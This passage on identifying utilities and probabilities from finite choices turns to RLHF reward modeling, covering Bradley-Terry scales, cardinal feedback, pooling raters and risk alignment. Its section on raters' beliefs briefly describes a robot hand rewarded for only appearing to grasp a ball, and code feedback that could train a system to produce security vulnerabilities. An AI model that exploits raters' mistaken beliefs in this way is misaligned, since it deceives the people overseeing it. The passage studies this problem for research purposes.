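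Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that people make random errors and choose better actions more often than worse ones. An observer who assumes this will misread Tomas, because he makes the same mistake every morning. Other researchers have modeled particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and inferred them together with the person's goals.

*Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a follow-up that Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, learns the planner from data. It starts from a planner that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit someone whose errors are systematic. The method assumes that the true planner is close to that starting point, so it doesn't refute the theorem. Under that assumption, it would favor the Tomas who wants to catch his train over the one who wants to miss it and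 plans in reverse.

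## What a finite set of choices can identify

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The uniqueness theorems of Savage, Köbberling and Wakker, and Buchak also rely on answers to infinitely many questions. A real observer may see only fifty of a person's choices. Even if the assumed decision rule is right and outcomes have the same value in every state, those choices are usually consistent with a range of probabilities and utilities.

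### The regularity assumptions

Besides conditions such as Tradeoff Consistency, the uniqueness theorems use background conditions, or *regularity assumptions*. Different theorems use different selections from this list:

| Assumption | What it does in the proofs | Can finitely many choices contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the agent can compare any two acts | Gives every question an answer | Partly, if choices conflict |
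| Continuity: tiny changes in outcomes never cause a jump in preference | Fills in utilities between the measured points | No |
| Intermediate outcomes: some outcome makes a gamble exactly as good as its alternative | Turns preferences into equations | Only if there are few enough outcomes to try them all |
| Arbitrarily fine events: the agent can divide any event into less probable ones | Turns a ranking of events into exact probabilities | No |
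| Archimedean condition: finitely many equal steps in utility reach any outcome | Puts all utilities on one numerical scale | No |

Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. Suppose a debtor must repay $1,000 tomorrow. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the debtor's utility approaches 0.4 as the money rises toward $1,000, then jumps to 0.6. The debtor might prefer a bet that pays the best outcome if it rains and the worst if it doesn't to every sum below $1,000, but prefer $1,000 to the bet. The observer then learns only that the debtor's probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. No finite set of choices could prove the jump exists, because a steep but continuous curve would fit them too.

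Without intermediate outcomes, the observer gets inequalities instead of equations. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it gets a house, a car or nothing, and utility is scaled so that the house is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. If the agent prefers the car to a bet that wins the house if it rains and nothing otherwise, the observer learns that the car's utility is greater than the agent's probability of rain, but doesn't learn either number.

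Unless events can be divided finely, a ranking of events by likelihood fits many probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 for sun, cloud and rain rank every combination of the three in the same order as 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Choices between bets that all use the same two prizes can't distinguish these beliefs, although choices over a rich set of outcomes could.

An agent violates the Archimedean condition if no sum of money makes up for even a slightly higher risk of death. The observer can still compare increments of money with each other, but cannot measure the value of survival in dollars. No finite set of choices can establish such a violation, because an agent who has refused a million offers might accept the next.

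"Regularity" means something else in theories of random choice, which give each option a chance of being chosen. There it means that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the chance that the agent picks one already on it. If a diner choosing between soup and salad orders soup 60% of the time, adding pie to the menu may lower that figure but not raise it. An observer can test this by offering the same menus many times. None of the uniqueness theorems above uses this condition.

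### When preferences are incomplete

Suppose Farid has no single probability for rain but finds every probability from 0.25 to 0.5 reasonable, and each extra dollar is worth the same to him. He prefers one act to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility at all of those probabilities. He therefore prefers the $100 rain ticket to any sure sum below $25, and prefers any sure sum above $50 to the ticket. He has no preference between the ticket and a sure sum from $25 to $50.

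Savage's small bonus shows that Farid isn't indifferent between the ticket and $35. If he were, he would choose $36 over the ticket, but he is still undecided. The observer can identify only a set of probabilities for him, rather than a single one.

Greta has the same gap between $25 and $50 for a different reason. She is sure that the probability of rain is one half, but can't decide whether she values money as Mara does or as Nils does. Offering a fair coin toss for $100 distinguishes her from Farid, because he values it at exactly $50 and she still has the gap.

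In practice, Farid has to pick something, and an observer who sees only his choice will infer a preference he doesn't have. His choices may reveal that his preferences are incomplete if he buys one portfolio when another would have cost no more, and later buys the other when the first would have cost less. But a slip or a change of mind could produce the same reversal. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2016) point out in *What Are Asset Demand Tests of Expected Utility Really Testing?* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned whether preferences are complete.

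### One portfolio, two explanations

In many recent experiments, people divide a budget between securities that each pay one unit of money if a particular state occurs. Someone who buys one portfolio rejects all the others that the budget would have bought, so the purchase reveals more than a choice between two gambles would.

Suppose Lena and Saul each have 5 units to spend, and a security for either of two states costs 1. Both buy 4 units payable in state 1 and 1 unit payable in state 2. An expected utility maximizer spends the budget so that a little more money spent on either security would add the same expected utility:

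p(1)u′(x₁)/q₁ = p(2)u′(x₂)/q₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts bought, q₁ and q₂ are the prices, and u′ is *marginal utility*, the slope of the utility function. With equal prices, p(1)u′(4) = p(2)u′(1).

If utility is logarithmic, u′(x) is 1/x, so p(1)/4 = p(2) and p(1) = 0.8. If utility is the square root of money, u′(x) is 1/(2√x), so p(1)/4 = p(2)/2 and p(1) = 2/3. Suppose the logarithmic description is true of Lena and the square-root description of Saul. The purchase can't show this, but changing the price in state 1 does:

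| Price in state 1 | Price in state 2 | Lena buys | Saul buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 1.67 and 1.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.63 and 2.5 |

When the price doubles, Lena's holdings are in the ratio 2 to 1 and Saul's are in the ratio 1 to 1. This tells them apart if the observer already knows that utility is either logarithmic or a square root. Without that knowledge, Lena's first two purchases fit any p(1) from 2/3 up to, but not including, 1. They imply that

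u′(4) = [p(2)/p(1)] × u′(1)

u′(2) = 2 × [p(2)/p(1)] × u′(1)

A risk-averse expected utility maximizer has a concave utility function, so u′(2) can't exceed u′(1), and p(1) must be at least twice p(2). Nothing limits p(1) from above. Someone who gives state 1 a probability of 0.99 would also make both purchases if money lost nearly all its value to them after the first unit.

The most informative prices are those at which the agent buys equal amounts. If the utility function has no kink at that amount, its slope is the same on both sides of the equation and cancels, so the ratio of the prices equals the ratio of the probabilities. Lena buys equal amounts when the prices are 4 and 1, so her p(1) is 0.8. This inference assumes expected utility. Petra, who gives a weight of 2/3 to whichever side of a coin is worse for her, would buy equal amounts at any price ratio between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1.

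### A test for finite data

An observer can also ask whether any probabilities and any concave utility function fit a set of purchases. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, answer this with a condition they call the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, or SARSEU. Take any list of pairs of purchased amounts that meets these requirements:

- In each pair, the first amount is larger than the second.
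- Each state appears as often among the first amounts as among the second amounts.
- Each purchase appears as often among the first amounts as among the second amounts.

Each pair has a price ratio, which is the price of the first amount's security divided by the price of the second's. SARSEU requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1 for every such list.

This follows from the equation for Lena and Saul, which can be written as p(s)u′(x) = λₖq for an amount x bought in state s as part of purchase k. Here λₖ is the extra expected utility that another unit of budget would bring. The observer knows the price q but none of the other three quantities. The requirements on states and purchases make all the probabilities and all the λs cancel, which leaves a product of ratios of marginal utilities. Each ratio is at most 1 because u is concave and each pair puts the larger amount first.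 Echenique and Saito also prove the converse, so a set of purchases passes exactly when a risk-averse expected utility maximizer who gives every state some probability could have made them.

One of their examples fails:

| Purchase | Prices in states 1 and 2 | Amounts in states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 8 and 0 |

The 8 state 1 units in B are paired with the 2 state 1 units in A, and the 2 state 2 units in A with the 0 state 2 units in B. The price ratios are 1/1 and 2/1, so their product is 2. The agent bought less of the state 2 security when it was relatively cheaper. The two purchases are still consistent with a single set of preferences, since B's portfolio would have cost 8 at A's prices and the agent spent 6. Echenique and Saito show that a risk-averse agent who finds the states equally probable, but doesn't maximize expected utility, could make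 both purchases.

With two states and two purchases, lists of two pairs are enough. Larger data sets may require longer lists. Tradeoff Consistency needs only a few questions at a time because its theorem assumes a rich set of outcomes that connects them, whereas finite data leave gaps. Taking logarithms turns the test into linear inequalities, which a computer can check quickly. The same inequalities give the lowest and highest odds that fit the data, which for Lena are 2/3 and 1.

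Someone like Vera, for whom money is worth more on dry days, passes the test whenever Nils does, because her choices match his. Echenique and Saito also give a version of the test for state-dependent utility, in which both amounts in a pair must belong to the same state. Purchases A and B fail this version too, since both of their pairs meet that requirement.

Now suppose an agent buys 3 and 2 units of money for states 1 and 2 at prices of 2 and 1, and later buys 4 and 5 units at prices of 1 and 2. These choices violate SARSEU, because state 1 would have to be at least twice as probable as state 2 in the first purchase and at most half as probable in the second. They satisfy the state-dependent version, because money in state 1 might lose most of its value after the third unit while money in state 2 keeps its value. But we can't infer from this how probable the agent finds either state.

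Purchases can't test everything that expected utility implies, either. In an example from Kubler, Selden and Wei, an agent scores each portfolio by multiplying its expected utility by the probability of state 1. While the probabilities stay fixed, the multiplication doesn't change which portfolio is best. But the agent may prefer one of two lotteries with identical chances of every prize, just because the probability of state 1 differs between them. To detect this, Kubler and colleagues suggest also asking people to compare lotteries.

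### How far choices are from the theory

Because a single mistake can make a set of choices fail an exact test, researchers also measure how badly the choices fail. To compute the usual measure, the *critical cost-efficiency index*, they shrink every budget by the same proportion until the remaining comparisons no longer conflict. A score of 0.95 means that they must ignore portfolios costing between 95% and 100% of what the agent spent.

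Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, object that the standard index measures how consistent choices are with maximizing some utility function, so it misses many violations of expected utility. For example, it gives purchases A and B a perfect score of 1. Their alternative, e*, measures how far the agent's odds between states would have to shift for expected utility to explain the choices, with 0 meaning no shift is needed. To explain A and B, the odds of state 1 against state 2 must double between the purchases, which gives an e* of 1.

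The measure e* gives the size of an agent's departure from expected utility. It is provably the same whether we explain the departure by shifting the agent's beliefs, the prices the agent perceives, or the utility of money in each state. So e* doesn't reveal whether unstable beliefs, misread prices or fluctuating tastes caused the departure.

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to surveys of 3,724 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Each person divided 25 budgets between two states that they knew to be equally likely. Only five people fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly. The median e* was between 2.1 and 2.7 in the three surveys, so at least one purchase by a typical person implied odds more than three times too high or too low. Each person's worst purchase determines their e*, but dropping their one or two worst choices didn't change how e* related to age, education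 or the standard index. A statistical test that treated the departures as misread prices rejected expected utility for at most 30% of the Dutch participants.

Andrews proposes another measure, for testing AI systems, that depends on how different the purchased amounts are. It counts a comparison only if the larger amount still exceeds the smaller after being multiplied by a number E. The score is the largest E at which the data pass SARSEU. Purchases A and B score 0.25, because the failure depends on 8 units being more than 2. If the agent had bought 2.01 units in B instead of 8, the score would be about 0.995, but e* would still be 1. Andrews prefers a measure that changes gradually with the choices.

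### Fifty portfolios per person

The most detailed evidence on people comes from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzes an experiment from 2014. In that experiment, 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three securities. They knew the probability of one state (1/3), but only the combined probability of the other two (2/3). At the end, the experimenters paid out one randomly selected choice. The comparison group was 168 people who faced the same task but knew that every state had a probability of 1/3.

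Their method adapts the cost-efficiency index to several theories. It assumes no formula for utility and, unlike SARSEU, doesn't assume that people dislike risk. Only 20 of the 154 people made choices that fitted some utility function perfectly, and none fitted expected utility perfectly. These are the percentages who came close:

| Theory | Score above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
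| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Equal probabilities, with any attitude to risk | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Extra weight on the better or worse of the two unknown states | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Whichever of the previous two fits the person better | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Any rule that treats the unknown states alike and respects the known chances | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility with equal probabilities is a special case of the second theory, so it could fit the choices of at most 44.8% of these people with a score above 0.9. Allowing unequal probabilities for the unknown states didn't materially improve the fit.

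More flexible theories always fit at least as well, so a higher percentage alone is weak evidence for them. Dembo and colleagues therefore simulated people who chose at random but were just as close to having equal probabilities as the real participants. Treating the unknown states differently from the known one improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, which suggests that many participants did react to unknown probabilities. One participant almost always bought nearly equal amounts of the two securities with unknown probabilities, but a different amount of the third. That person scored 0.660 for expected utility and 0.852 for the rule with extra weight on one of the unknown states.

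People were about as consistent with expected utility when two of the probabilities were unknown as when they knew all three. Most made directly conflicting choices, with a median of four conflicting pairs, and everyone who was inconsistent had at least one such pair. Dembo and colleagues interpret these conflicts as incomplete preferences. They may be right, but the experiment had no equivalent of Savage's small bonus to distinguish incomplete preferences from inattention.

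An experiment run after the 2014 one found less support for theories that use sets of probabilities. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) tested students in California and a sample of American adults on bets about colored chips or simulated stock prices. Most participants' choices were consistent with maximizing some utility function, but the vast majority failed the test for expected utility. *Maxmin expected utility*, which judges an act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities, fitted only one participant whose choices did not also fit expected utility.

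The designs may explain part of the difference. In the 2014 experiment, people could reduce their exposure to the unknown probabilities and still take a risk on the known one. In the later experiment, every state had an unknown probability, so people could avoid the unknown probabilities only by avoiding risk altogether.

Even when a theory with sets of probabilities fits a person's choices, those choices may not identify the set. Suppose a person in the 2014 experiment gives a weight of 1/2 to the worse of the two unknown states, 1/6 to the better one and 1/3 to the known state. The person may consider every division of the remaining 2/3 probability between the unknown states possible, and give a weight of three quarters to the worst case and one quarter to the best case. Or the person may consider only probabilities between 1/6 and 1/2 for each unknown state, and count only the worst case.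 Dembo and colleagues point out that both descriptions lead to the same choices from every budget, so observing more purchases wouldn't show how uncertain this person is about the two states.

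## Whether human feedback fixes a cardinal utility

Developers of AI chatbots face the same measurement problem with very large data sets. Much of their evidence about which responses people value consists of choices between two responses. In a standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they turn these choices into numerical scores and train the chatbot to raise its average score. The scores have to be a cardinal utility, because the sizes of the differences between them affect which chatbot has the highest average. But a choice between two finished responses shows only which one the person prefers.

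### From comparisons to a training target

A person called a *rater* sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, usually a large neural network, that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that response A beats response B equal the difference between their scores, so

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

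The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, and trains the chatbot to increase

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives response y to prompt x, and the sum runs over all prompts and responses. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its original behavior. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular variant, makes the same assumptions but trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

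Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C. One chatbot always gives B, and another gives A half the time and C half the time. If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the two chatbots have the same average score. If the scores are 10, 1 and 0, the second chatbot has the higher average, and if they are 2, 1.9 and 0, the first does. All three sets of scores fit the raters' ranking.

### Where the scale comes from

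Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would have the rater choose between response B for certain and a lottery over responses A and C. RLHF raters aren't offered lotteries, so the scale comes from how inconsistent their choices are. The Bradley-Terry model puts the scores of A and B close together if raters prefer A only slightly more often than not, and far apart if they nearly always prefer A.

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. In a logistic model, the score difference is the log of the odds, so each step is ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference between A and C is then 4.4, or odds of 81 to 1, and A should beat C 98.8% of the time. If errors in judgment instead follow a normal distribution, another common assumption, each step is 1.28 standard deviations. The two steps add to 2.56, and A should beat C 99.5% of the time. It would take roughly a thousand comparisons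 of A with C to tell these predictions apart.

In this case, both assumptions place B halfway between C and A. They give different results if the developer knows only that A beats B 90% of the time and beats C 98.8% of the time. Bradley-Terry still places B halfway, but normal errors place it only 43% of the way up from C, so the erratic chatbot now ranks above the reliable one. Comparing B with C directly would help distinguish the two assumptions, since Bradley-Terry predicts that B wins 90% of the time and normal errors predict 83%.

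Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove how much can be learned about a person's values from their comparisons of sequences of actions. If the person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry pattern exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the differences in value between sequences. If the person never makes an error, the result depends on the environment. At best, the comparisons determine the reward for every step up to a choice of unit, and at worst they determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. Comparisons can therefore be more informative when the person makes errors in the assumed pattern than when they make none. Preferences among lotteries over sequences determine the values up to a choice of zero point and unit, without any assumption about errors.

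Even a correct model of the errors might not measure how strongly raters prefer one response to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements that nearly every rater would choose. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. If both win 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry gives them the same score difference, 4.6. How often people pick a response depends on how easily they can see that it is better, which may have little to do with how much they care.

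### One label per pair

Comparisons identify the difference between two responses' scores if the same rater compares them many times, the errors are independent and have the assumed form, and neither response wins every time. The developer doesn't need to test every pair, as long as a chain of tested pairs connects any two responses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that under these conditions the Bradley-Terry method recovers the rater's utilities except for their zero point.

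Whitfill and Slocum note that real data sets typically contain one label per pair. A single win for A over B is possible at any score difference, and the formula fits it best when the difference is infinite. The reward model still produces moderate scores because it gives similar responses similar scores, so a win on one prompt affects the scores on others. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) write in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF must rely entirely on this generalization to learn how strong preferences are. The sizes of the score differences therefore depend partly on which comparisons the network happens to treat as similar.

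### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that rankings alone can't always determine which model a developer would prefer. Suppose two chatbots differ on only two prompts. The first gives the better response to a medical question, and the second gives the better response to a request for a poem. A developer who cares more about the medical question prefers the first chatbot, and one who cares more about the poem prefers the second. Both developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, so their comparison data are identical. Any training method that uses only this data must pick the same chatbot for both developers, and it will be the wrong choice for one of them.

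Counting wins doesn't measure how much better each winning response is. In another of the paper's examples, one chatbot corrects a medical error, which is worth 100. The other has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each, so it wins on two prompts out of three.

The theorem applies to every method that uses only comparisons, but it assumes that each label correctly identifies the better response. It would not cover repeated labels with errors of a known form, so the argument also depends on the objections to Bradley-Terry.

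It also matters only if training forces the developer to trade one prompt off against another. To test this, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a DPO run. The average loss, a measure of how badly the chatbot fits the comparisons, fell as intended, but on 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it started.

### Prompts as states

The average score has the same form as Anscombe and Aumann's theory. A prompt corresponds to a state and a response to an outcome. A chatbot corresponds to an act, because it assigns a lottery over responses to each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum use this match to show that a developer's preferences among chatbots satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence exactly when there are scores r(x, y) such that the developer always prefers the chatbot with the higher total.

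Anscombe and Aumann also required an outcome to have the same value in every state. That assumption is unreasonable here because "yes" is a good answer to some prompts and a terrible answer to others. Utility must therefore depend on the state, and by the rescaling argument we can't split the score into the weight of a prompt and the quality of a response. This doesn't matter for choosing a chatbot, because the choice depends only on weight multiplied by quality.

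Their uniqueness result says how much freedom remains. Two sets of scores represent the same preferences exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some numbers b(x). The zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, but all prompts must share one unit. If a developer multiplied the scores on the medical question alone by ten, every comparison of two responses would come out the same, but a different chatbot might have the highest total.

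### When a ranking is enough

If the chatbot could give its best response to every prompt, the developer would need no common unit. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a related case for ordinal feedback, arguing that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, not predict how often each would win. That is true for a system that writes several responses to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. But it doesn't address the two-developer argument, which concerns training that improves some responses at the expense of others.

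Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, offer a practical defense. They start from a training method called GRPO, in which the chatbot writes a group of responses to each prompt and the developer standardizes their scores:

(score − average score in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

Standardizing scores within each prompt already discards the common unit. If two responses differ by 0.2 on one prompt and two others differ by 100 on another, both pairs get the same standardized scores. Choi and colleagues go further and keep only the ranks, which they space evenly from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. They reason that reward models learn from comparisons, so the models' rankings are more reliable than the sizes of their score differences.

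Ranks worked better in their experiments with three sizes of language model. In a summarization task with the largest model, training on ranks took only 100 steps to match ordinary GRPO's final test score. At that point, an AI judge preferred the rank-trained model's summaries to those of the finished GRPO model 52% of the time. This suggests that score differences within a prompt contain a lot of noise. But the experiment couldn't detect the failure that concerns Whitfill and Slocum, because neither method keeps a common unit across prompts and win rates count a trivial improvement as much as a vital one.

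Other researchers collect more than which response a rater prefers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", and learns how large a score difference each grade represents. Its predictions were within one grade of the rater's label about 85% of the time. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) finds that people's full ratings predict new ratings better than comparisons derived from them. Graded labels could separate the spelling mistake from the dangerous advice. But they are still ordinal, and "much better" may not mean the same size of difference on every prompt.

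### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters to pick the better of two responses and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The developer then fits scores whose differences match these amounts as closely as possible. If value is linear in money and the data cover every prompt and pair of responses, the chatbot with the highest average score is the one the developer prefers.

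They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five raters, who said that stating an amount made the task take about 6–10% longer. They also adapted DPO to use the amounts and compared this cardinal version with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

The first experiment used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which chatbot they preferred overall. The cardinal method selected a preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the cardinal method was right in 91.7% and DPO in 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the rater was indifferent. The 48 cases therefore included 12 ties, 32 cases where only the cardinal method was right, and 4 where only DPO was right.

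This is the most direct evidence for the proposal, but Whitfill and Slocum report that they piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which makes a favorable result more likely. Also, the raters judged the chatbots overall after putting amounts on the three prompts, so some may have just added up their own numbers.

The second experiment used an existing reward model instead of people to supply the "true" scores. The cardinal method learned from the exact score differences, while DPO learned only which response scored higher. The chatbot trained on score differences had a 50% higher average score, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO chatbot did after 14,000. So strength of preference is very useful when the developer can measure it perfectly.

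The third experiment trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the raters' stated amounts. These are the results on new examples:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
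| Improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, the cardinal version does better on what matters and worse on style. But several of the figures are close to or below the 50% expected from guessing, and the experiment has no significance tests. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. With a weaker penalty the first row becomes 50.0% and 65.0%, and with a stronger one both figures fall to 34.0%.

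Whitfill and Slocum also object to Bradley-Terry because the stated amounts don't follow the bell-shaped *logistic* distribution that the model uses. This objection is weak because the model describes how judgments of one pair vary when raters repeat them, whereas how amounts vary from pair to pair also depends on which pairs are in the data set.

### Whether money measures value

The method assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the rater. This is false for Nils, whose utility is the square root of his money. With $100 to spend, he has a utility of 10. He will pay $19 for an improvement worth 1 unit, since that leaves him $81 and a utility of 9. He will pay $75 for an improvement worth 5 units, which is only about four times as much. The error shrinks when the payments are a small part of his budget. With $10,000, he would pay $199 and $975, a ratio of 4.9. The linear approximation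 is therefore reasonable for small improvements, such as polishing a sentence, but poor for advice on which someone's life may depend.

Olga does value every dollar equally, so if she might pay $1 for one improvement and $5 for another, both answers would measure her utility correctly. But the training target treats a one-in-five chance of the second improvement as equal to the first for certain. Olga gives that chance a weight of 1/25, so it is worth only 20 cents to her. The theorem excludes her by assuming independence, and the experiments didn't ask raters to choose between lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring ratings from lottery choices in future work, which would test this assumption.

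The raters didn't pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. They divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, so someone who doubled every answer would have no extra influence. But doubling only the answers about medical safety, because a low figure would look callous, would distort the scores. The raters also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to state what they thought others would say. Even so, they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

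### Raters' mistaken beliefs

A rater judges what they believe a system did, which may differ from what it actually did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who took this feedback at face value would conclude that people prefer the hand to be in front of the ball.

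Lang and Forré describe each behavior by its *features*. They assume that the behavior's value is found by multiplying each feature's strength by how much the person values that feature, then adding the results. The rater's score is calculated the same way, but with the strengths the rater believes are present. One of their examples concerns computer code. Suppose the rater values valid code at 3, simplicity at 1, a syntax error at −2 and a security vulnerability at −5.

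| Code | What the rater believes it contains | What it really contains | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Validity | Validity, a vulnerability | 3 |
| 2 | Validity, a syntax error | The same | 1 |
| 3 | Validity, simplicity | The same | 4 |
| 4 | Validity (strength 2), syntax errors (strength 3) | The same | 0 |

A developer who assumes that the rater noticed everything will conclude that vulnerabilities have a value of 0, since the first piece of code scores 3 even though it contains one. A developer who knows what the rater believed will correctly work out the values of validity, simplicity and syntax errors, but will learn nothing about vulnerabilities, because the rater didn't think any of the code contained one. Any value for vulnerabilities fits the scores, including a positive one that would train the system to produce them.

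Suppose the rater also sees a fifth piece of valid code, notices its vulnerability, and scores it −2. The developer who knows the rater's beliefs can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 to the rater, and can correct the value of the first piece of code from 3 to −2. The developer who ignores beliefs sees two pieces of code with identical features but scores of 3 and −2. The value for vulnerabilities that best fits both scores is −2.5, half their true importance to the rater.

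Lang and Forré prove exactly how much remains unknown in general. Let E be the function that turns the values of features into the rater's scores, and Λ the function that turns them into the true values of behaviors. Let V contain all the feature values that the developer considers possible. The remaining ambiguity is then

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

where ker E contains every change in the feature values that leaves all the rater's scores the same. So the developer can't rule out any change that the feedback would never reflect, and the ambiguity is whatever such changes do to the value of real behavior. It disappears if the true features of every possible behavior are a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed were in the examples. The rater can be wrong about some examples, provided that others make up for it.

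This result assumes numerical scores, so it doesn't address the problem of the scale. It also requires the developer to know the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing any model of beliefs that can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tried this. The developer can't infer the beliefs from the scores alone, because a rater who missed the vulnerability and a rater who saw it but didn't care would both have given the first piece of code a 3. The developer could tell them apart by asking them to list the faults they found.

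Raters' preferences also depend on their beliefs about what a system will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving will prefer the short road, but a car that learns this preference and drives imperfectly may go over the edge. When Dandekar and colleagues changed what human raters believed about a system's abilities, the raters' preferences changed significantly. The developer can also introduce errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that when a learning system has to estimate facts it can't observe, mistakes in those estimates carry over into the values it learns.

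### Pooling raters with different scales

Choices fix each person's utility only up to a zero point and a unit, so they can't show whether one person's unit is larger than another's. But reward models combine the labels of many people. Suppose two raters value A over B equally, but one is careful and picks A 90% of the time, while the other is often distracted and picks A 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry gives a score difference of 2.2 for the careful rater and 0.85 for the distracted one, as if the careful rater cared more than twice as much.

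Dividing each rater's stated payments by their standard deviation is one way to choose a common unit. It assumes that all raters care equally about the responses they see, so it would magnify the answers of someone who hardly minds which response they get. Kaufmann and colleagues use signs of how strong a preference is, such as how quickly the rater answers. They rank comparisons by strength only within each rater's answers, because some people are faster than others at everything. In tests with simulated response times, this method needed 61–83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to perform equally well.

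Gölz and colleagues show that pooling can lose information even when everyone has the same scale and makes the same kind of errors. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user's log odds of choosing one response over another are β times the difference in utility. Suppose β is 5, 10% of users give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, and the other 90% give A 0 and B 0.044. The minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks B about 55% of the time. Overall, each response wins half the comparisons, so the reward model gives them equal scores, even though A's average utility is 0.1 and B's is only 0.04.

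The minority's strong preferences count for too little because a user can't choose A more than 100% of the time. If each user provides only one comparison, no method can solve this, however many users there are. Gölz and colleagues prove that with β = 5 and many possible responses, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility.

RLHF does worse than this limit, and with the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, it can do exponentially worse as β grows. *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the limit without scoring responses. It looks for a chatbot whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other chatbot the developer could train. This is a good argument for using ordinal data without converting it into scores, though at β = 5 more than half of the achievable utility can still be lost under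 the guarantee.

### Learning a user's attitude to risk

An AI system that acts for someone also needs to know what risks that person would take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both like restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are sure of getting one at B. Nate tries A, and Kate goes to B.

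Suppose that, for both of them, A has a utility of 5, B 2, and no dinner 0. Trying A then has an expected utility of 2.5, so Nate could be maximizing expected utility. If Kate maximizes risk-weighted expected utility, her r(1/2) must be less than 0.4. An assistant that assumed she maximizes expected utility would instead conclude that A has a utility of less than 4 for her, and might stop suggesting it even on nights when a table was certain.

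Comparisons of finished dinners would not reveal this difference, since Nate and Kate rank them the same way. Comparisons of plans might reveal it, once the assistant has measured Kate's utilities with the tradeoff method. If she is then indifferent between B and a stated 70% chance of A, her r(0.7) is 0.4. The assistant would also have to check whether she treats stated chances the same way as her own guesses about queues, because many people don't.

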